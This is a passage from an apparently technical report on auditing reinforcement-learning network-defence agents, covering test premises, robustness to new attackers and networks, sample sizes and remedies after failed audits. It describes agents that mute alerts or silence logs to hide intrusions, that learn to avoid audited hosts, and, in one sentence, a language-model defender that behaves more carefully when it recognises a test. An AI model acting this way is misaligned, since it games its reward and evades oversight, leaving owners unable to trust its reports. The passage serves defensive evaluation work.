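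Planted events mainly take up analysts' time. If the team plants 300 a month and an analyst spends five minutes on each resulting alert, that takes 25 hours a month. A program outside the agent's control can check for the alert and close it automatically, but then the test no longer covers the analyst's work. The agent may also react to a planted event by restoring a server that people are using. The team can avoid most of this disruption by starting with mild events, such as a single failed login, and saving more alarming ones for times when an outage would do little harm.

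## What a passed audit shows and what a failed one calls for

Suppose a policy has passed every check. Its return agrees with the true state, cancelling its effects on the records costs it nothing, and the records it can alter match the ones it can't. The owner would like to conclude that the policy will defend the network. So far, though, the owner knows only how it behaved in the tests, and the conclusion needs five premises:

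1. The attackers in the tests resemble the ones to come.
2. The state variables cover what matters to the owner.
3. The agent could not alter the evidence.
4. The owner deploys the same policy that the auditor tested, in the same kind of setting.
5. The auditor ran enough tests to see rare failures.

An owner can be fairly confident of each premise and still have a weak case. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The policy may still defend the network if a premise is false, but the audit is then much weaker evidence that it will.

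### Pitfalls in published research

The survey by McFadden and colleagues, which supplied the example of the locked accounts, gives an idea of how often published work falls short. They narrowed 1,603 papers down to 66 influential ones from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) to a security task. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. Six of the pitfalls bear directly on the premises:

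| Premise | Related pitfall | Papers with the pitfall, fully or partly |
|---|---|---:|
| Similar attackers | No adequate allowance for attackers, networks or software that change | 54.5% |
| Relevant state variables | Faulty modelling of the security task | 34.9% |
| Same policy and setting | Oversimplified environment | 40.9% |
| Same policy and setting | Requirements that a real deployment can't meet | 28.8% |
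| Enough runs | Too little analysis of how training runs vary | 66.7% |
| Enough runs | No clear evidence that the policy had converged | 71.2% |

Modelling is faulty when the environment breaks the mathematical assumptions of reinforcement learning or doesn't represent the real security problem. The reviewers found a clear fault of this kind in 25.8% of the papers and a minor one in 9.1%. The most common pitfall was missing evidence that the policy had converged, meaning that it had settled into a stable strategy.

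The survey has no figure for the premise about evidence, because none of its 11 pitfalls concerns an agent that can alter the records used to judge it. Its other figures apply only loosely to network defence, since seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous cyber defence and the rest cover tasks such as evading malware detectors and testing websites. The reviewers gave ambiguous papers the benefit of the doubt, so some pitfalls may be more common than the table suggests. The convergence figure could instead overstate the problem, because a policy may well have converged even if its paper has no graph to show it.

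### Attackers the agent has not met

McFadden and colleagues also measured how changing the attacker affects a defender's return. They trained defenders in MiniCAGE against B-line, Meander or a mixture of the two, then tested each defender against all three. The figures are average returns, and the best possible return is zero.

| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against both |
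|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

An auditor who tested the first defender only against B-line would have missed a loss against Meander more than five times as large. Training against both attackers narrows the gap, but each specialist still does better against its own attacker. The last column is a poor basis for choosing a defender, so results for each attacker need to appear separately. In that column, the B-line specialist and the defender trained against both are 1.2 points apart, well within the margins of error, although the specialist is much weaker against Meander.

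These are returns, so an audit would have to repeat the comparison with the true state.

Learned defenders can do worse against a new attacker even when it is weaker than the old one. Wolk and colleagues changed one rule in the Meander attacker, which normally avoids machines it has already exploited, so that it could attack any machine it knew about. The new version wastes turns on machines it already holds, and against a defender that does nothing, it took 794 points instead of 972. Yet five of the six learned defenders did worse against it than against the original. The team's best agent, which came second in the CAGE 2 competition, fell from −19.5 to −26.8, and another fell from −22.8 to −37.5. All six still did far better than a script that only restores hosts, which scored −175. The losses are small, but they show that testers can't assume a policy able to handle a strong attacker can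 also handle a weaker one.

An attacker can also learn to avoid detection. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to damage an industrial process slowly through small, well-timed delays in the network that connects the controllers to the equipment. They tested it on a liquid-mixing system with real industrial hardware. It reduced the detection rates of five types of neural network by 17% to 28% without any knowledge of the detectors, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge of them. The study tested detectors, not learned defence policies, but a policy that relies on such detectors would receive fewer alerts from such an attack than it did in its tests.

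Hicks and colleagues recommend using attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies and adapt to the defender. They also point out that some real intruders gain access months or years before they do anything, which an episode of 100 steps can't represent. Until a policy has faced such attackers, passing the audit supports only the claim that it can defend against scripts like those in the test.

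### What the audit measures and who can change it

An audit that checks the wrong state variables would also miss the slow attack on the plant. The delays wear out equipment and spoil the product, but a score that counts only compromised hosts and disrupted controllers could stay perfect throughout. The auditor would have to measure product quality and valve wear to catch the damage.

An auditor can choose the variables by starting from what the network is for. *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, a 2025 account from the British defence company QinetiQ, describes an evaluation built around four objectives for the users of a military communication network. The evaluators measured how far each objective was met with no attack and no defence, then under attack, and then with the agent trying to recover the network. They also ran the agent with no attack to see whether it hindered the users.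 A policy that restored a machine at every step would do badly in that test, however few nodes were compromised.

It is easier to keep evidence independent of the agent in a simulator, because an agent that can only pick actions from a fixed menu cannot edit the simulator's list of compromised hosts. On a live network, independence depends on the agent's tools. Frazer-Nash (2024), a British engineering consultancy, built a training environment called CAESAR in which the defender acts through a commercial security program and can run custom commands on the hosts. An auditor of such a system would need to check whether that program also forwards the hosts' logs, because a command that stops the program would then stop the logs too. The evidence can also lose its independence after the audit, for instance if an administrator gives the agent an account on the log server to solve an unrelated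 problem.

### From the simulator to the network

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a training environment and the real system. Hicks and colleagues divide it into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning the simulation into a learning task, which means deciding what the agent observes, which actions it has, how a step relates to real time and how to compute the reward. An audit inside the simulator can't measure either part, because it treats the simulated network as the truth.

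The order of play is one such modelling decision. Bates and colleagues trained and tested each agent under the same order, but McFadden and colleagues switched the order after training. Defenders trained to move first scored −17.2 when they moved first and −72.7 when the attacker did. The switch had much less effect on defenders trained to move second, whose score fell from −15.8 to −21.0. Attackers and defenders don't take turns on a real network, so an owner can't know from a test under one order which of these situations deployment will resemble.

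Wolk and colleagues tested changes to the network itself. They took agents trained on the CAGE 2 network and ran them on three altered versions. In one, four user hosts swapped places, along with their operating systems and the attacker's routes from them. In another, two enterprise servers swapped places and operating systems. The third had extra routes from the user hosts to the servers. These scores add together the average returns for two attackers and three episode lengths:

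| Agent (place in CAGE 2) | Original network | User hosts swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-Ensemble (2nd) | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Transfer Learning (8th) | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Tuned PPO (10th) | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

Of these three, the agent that did best on the original network did worst on both networks with swapped machines. Each bit of the agents' observations refers to a particular host, so they had learnt behaviour specific to individual machines, including which decoys suit which operating system. The restoring script has no such machine-specific behaviour, and its score stayed within a few per cent of its original score. Wolk and colleagues consider the added routes the most realistic of the three changes, because an owner usually knows the machines but not every path between them. Most of the agents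 scored only slightly worse on the network with added routes.

There is less evidence from more realistic systems. In the project that QinetiQ describes, other companies trained the agents in PrimAITE, and QinetiQ's evaluators moved the best one to the more realistic PalisAIDE. They found differences in how the two environments were configured and concluded that more varied training could make the agent more robust. QinetiQ gives no scores, so we can't tell how much of its performance the agent kept after the move.

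Few researchers get as far as an emulated network, and *The MAL Simulator* describes a proper evaluation on one as a major project without much precedent. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the agents ran on a network of actual hosts, which required an interface to translate events into observations and the agents' choices into commands. An error in that interface could make a good policy restore the wrong machine, so the auditor has to test the policy and the interface together.

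*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) avoids the transfer by training its defender directly on what it calls an operational network. This is an emulated company network that has real software and real vulnerabilities but no real attackers or users. Training there removes much of the virtualisation gap, but moving the defender to a production network is still a further step.

A defender built on a language model might also recognise a test from details such as artificial host names or scripted traffic, and behave more carefully during it than on the live network.

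Even a perfect match at deployment may not last. McFadden and colleagues warn that routine changes such as a firewall or software update can degrade a policy without anyone noticing. Further training also changes the policy. An owner should treat a pass as applying only to one saved version of the policy on one configuration of the network, and repeat at least part of the audit when either changes.

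### How many runs are enough

McFadden and colleagues showed how much luck and settings matter by training 20 agents in MiniCAGE with PPO's default settings and 20 with each of three variants, which changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the limit on the size of each update. Changing a single setting drastically changed performance after 2.5 million steps. By then, agents with the default settings or the altered limit had levelled off, while the other two groups were still improving and varied more. At 500,000 steps, a lucky agent with the altered learning rate would have made that setting look like the second best of the four, although the average for that setting was lower.

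They recommend training at least five policies, and preferably 20 or 50, before making claims about a method. But a network's owner will run only one policy, and needs to test that one over many episodes. If it fails disastrously in one episode out of 500 on average, there is an 82% chance that 100 test episodes will contain no such failure. It takes about 1,500 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Those episodes also have to cover different attackers and networks, since 1,500 runs against B-line don't show how the policy performs against Meander.

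Convergence likewise matters more to a researcher than to this owner. A policy that was still improving when training stopped can earn a valid pass, provided nobody trains it further. However, unconverged policies can behave unpredictably in rare situations, and a short series of test episodes may include none of them.

### After a failed audit

An owner whose agent has failed an audit for suppressing records could run a simple script in the meantime, but the script may be far worse at defending the network. On the scale used in the table of altered networks, the restoring script of Wolk and colleagues scored −824, while their best agent scored −172 on the network that suited it least. Switching off an agent that defends well but occasionally mutes an alert could therefore do more harm than restricting it.

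There are four main remedies, and they differ in whether they affect the policy that is already running:

| Remedy | Effect on the current policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission to alter records | Blocks suppression at once | People have to tune the alerts |
| Require human approval | Blocks whatever the approver catches | Delay and analysts' time |
| Compute the reward from protected evidence | None until the agent trains again | Extra sensors, and rewards that arrive late |
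| Retrain | Replaces it | Computing time and a complete new audit |

*Removing the permission* is usually the first step. The owner can do this in the agent's software by masking the action, which prevents the agent from selecting it. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking actions that are invalid in the current state or beyond the agent's privileges, partly because it saves training time. Masking alone is a weak safeguard if the agent can run custom commands, because it can then stop a log in other ways. For such an agent, the owner has to withdraw the agent's rights on the log server and the detection system.

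An agent that is blocked from taking one bad action may still choose another. The agent in the earlier 1,000-step example muted in 310 of 400 compromised steps, restored in 40 and did something else in 50. Suppose it has the same probabilities in every compromised step, and that blocking the mute action spreads its probability over the other actions in proportion to their own. The agent would then restore with probability 40/90, or about 44%, instead of 10%. That is a big improvement without any training, but the agent would still fail to restore the host in more than half of compromised steps.

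Without the permission, the agent can no longer do the useful work it did with it. If it sensibly muted 40 noisy rules a week and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each, the team has to spend ten hours a week on that work. The agent can also still suppress some evidence, because restoring a host can erase its local log. The owner can require a copy of the log before each restore, but an intruder then stays on the machine until the copy is complete.

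*Human approval* keeps those actions available but slows the response. The slowest agent that Wolk and colleagues timed took 28 milliseconds to choose an action. If approval takes ten minutes and the attacker takes a new machine every five, the attacker gains two machines during each wait. Requiring approval for every action would also be impractical. An agent that acts once a minute makes 1,440 requests a day, which would take an analyst 12 hours at 30 seconds each. If only the 20 daily actions that affect records need approval, the analyst spends ten minutes a day on them, and urgent restores can go ahead without waiting.

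The approver needs evidence that the agent can't alter. Otherwise, a request to mute a rule may come with a tidy alert queue that the agent produced. A refusal should also block the same request for some time, because an approver who refuses 90% of harmful requests has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten, if the decisions are independent. Frazer-Nash has tried prototypes with military users to learn how different degrees of autonomy can build trust. But trust is different from catching bad requests, which an owner could measure by mixing known bad requests in with the real ones.

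*Computing the reward from protected evidence*, such as a network tap or an append-only log, removes the incentive to suppress the other records. But a policy that has already been trained will keep suppressing them, so this remedy works only with retraining. The protected sources also cover less. For example, a reward based on a tap alone would give the agent no reason to remove an intruder who sends no traffic.

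Protected evidence may also arrive late, for example if an investigator has to confirm each intrusion. With one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives four hours after the action carries 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, of its original weight. The training program can avoid this discounting by storing the episode and assigning the reward to the step where the action was taken, but then the agent learns nothing from the episode until the confirmation arrives.

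Retraining under the same reward would probably produce the same fault again, so the owner has to change the reward, the permissions or the training attackers first. How long retraining takes depends on where it happens. In a fast simulator, 2.5 million steps are routine, but at one step every ten seconds, roughly the pace of an emulated network, they would take 289 days. *FOE-Dreamer* reduces the time needed on the network by training the agent mostly on imagined episodes, which are generated by a model learnt from real ones. That model is itself a kind of simulator, so an agent could exploit its errors too.

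Retraining can also reduce performance. In the MiniCAGE experiment, adding Meander to the training cut the B-line specialist's loss against Meander from 104 points to 79 but doubled its loss against B-line. An owner who mainly fears direct attacks might reasonably decide not to retrain.

Some designs reduce the need to retrain when the network changes. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) adds neural-network layers that summarise a network of any size or layout in a fixed number of values, and it gives the agent a fixed set of actions. The agent can then defend a different network without retraining. Any faults in its policy would carry over, so the design helps when the network changes but not when the agent has learnt to hide intrusions.

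### Why some tests stay out of training

Adding the audit measure to the reward may correct a fault that the audit exposed. But Goodhart's law applies to audit measures too, so the measure then becomes much less useful as a check.

Suppose an agent gains reward by silencing the logs of 10 hosts out of 100, and the auditor checks the logging on 20 hosts. If the agent picks its hosts at random, all ten escape the check about 9.5% of the time, so the audit catches the agent about 90% of the time. The designer then adds a large penalty for any silent host among those 20 and retrains. The agent can still silence ten of the other 80, and training favours this because it earns the same reward without the penalty. The same audit now never catches the agent, because the agent has learnt to avoid the checked hosts, even though the checks are as accurate as before. Choosing a new random set of 20 hosts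 would restore the 90% detection rate, as long as the agent can't find out which ones they are.

*Baiting AI* gives a rough idea of how much hiding an audit from the agent can help. Its attacker avoided only a modest share of detections when it knew nothing about the detectors, and nearly all of them when it knew everything. An agent that trains on the audit measure is closer to the second situation, even if it has never seen the audit's code.

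An audit measure can become less reliable even if it is not part of the reward. Suppose a team trains 25 equally good policies, audits them all and keeps the one with the best score. If chance variation in the audit has a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about two points too high on average. A second test that was not used to choose the policy does not have this bias.

The same thing happens more slowly when a team keeps retraining until a policy passes. If a bad policy has a 10% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of seven bad policies passes is 52%. The auditor should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

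For these reasons, the auditor should divide the tests into two groups. The developers can use the first as often as they like to train agents and choose between policies. People who don't train the agent should keep the second, which would be easy given the division of labour between QinetiQ and the agents' developers. The second group should use an attacker, a network layout and a type of planted event that the agent has never encountered, because more episodes of a familiar test would mostly check whether the agent had been lucky.

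The agent can't learn from tests that are held back. In MiniCAGE, keeping Meander for the final test would mean deploying the B-line specialist, which loses about 25 points more per episode to Meander than the defender trained against both attackers. The owner could train on everything after the audit, but that would produce a new, untested policy. The owner gives up less by replacing the held-back tests regularly. When a policy fails one of these tests, the developers will want to know why, and once they do, that test belongs with the training tests.
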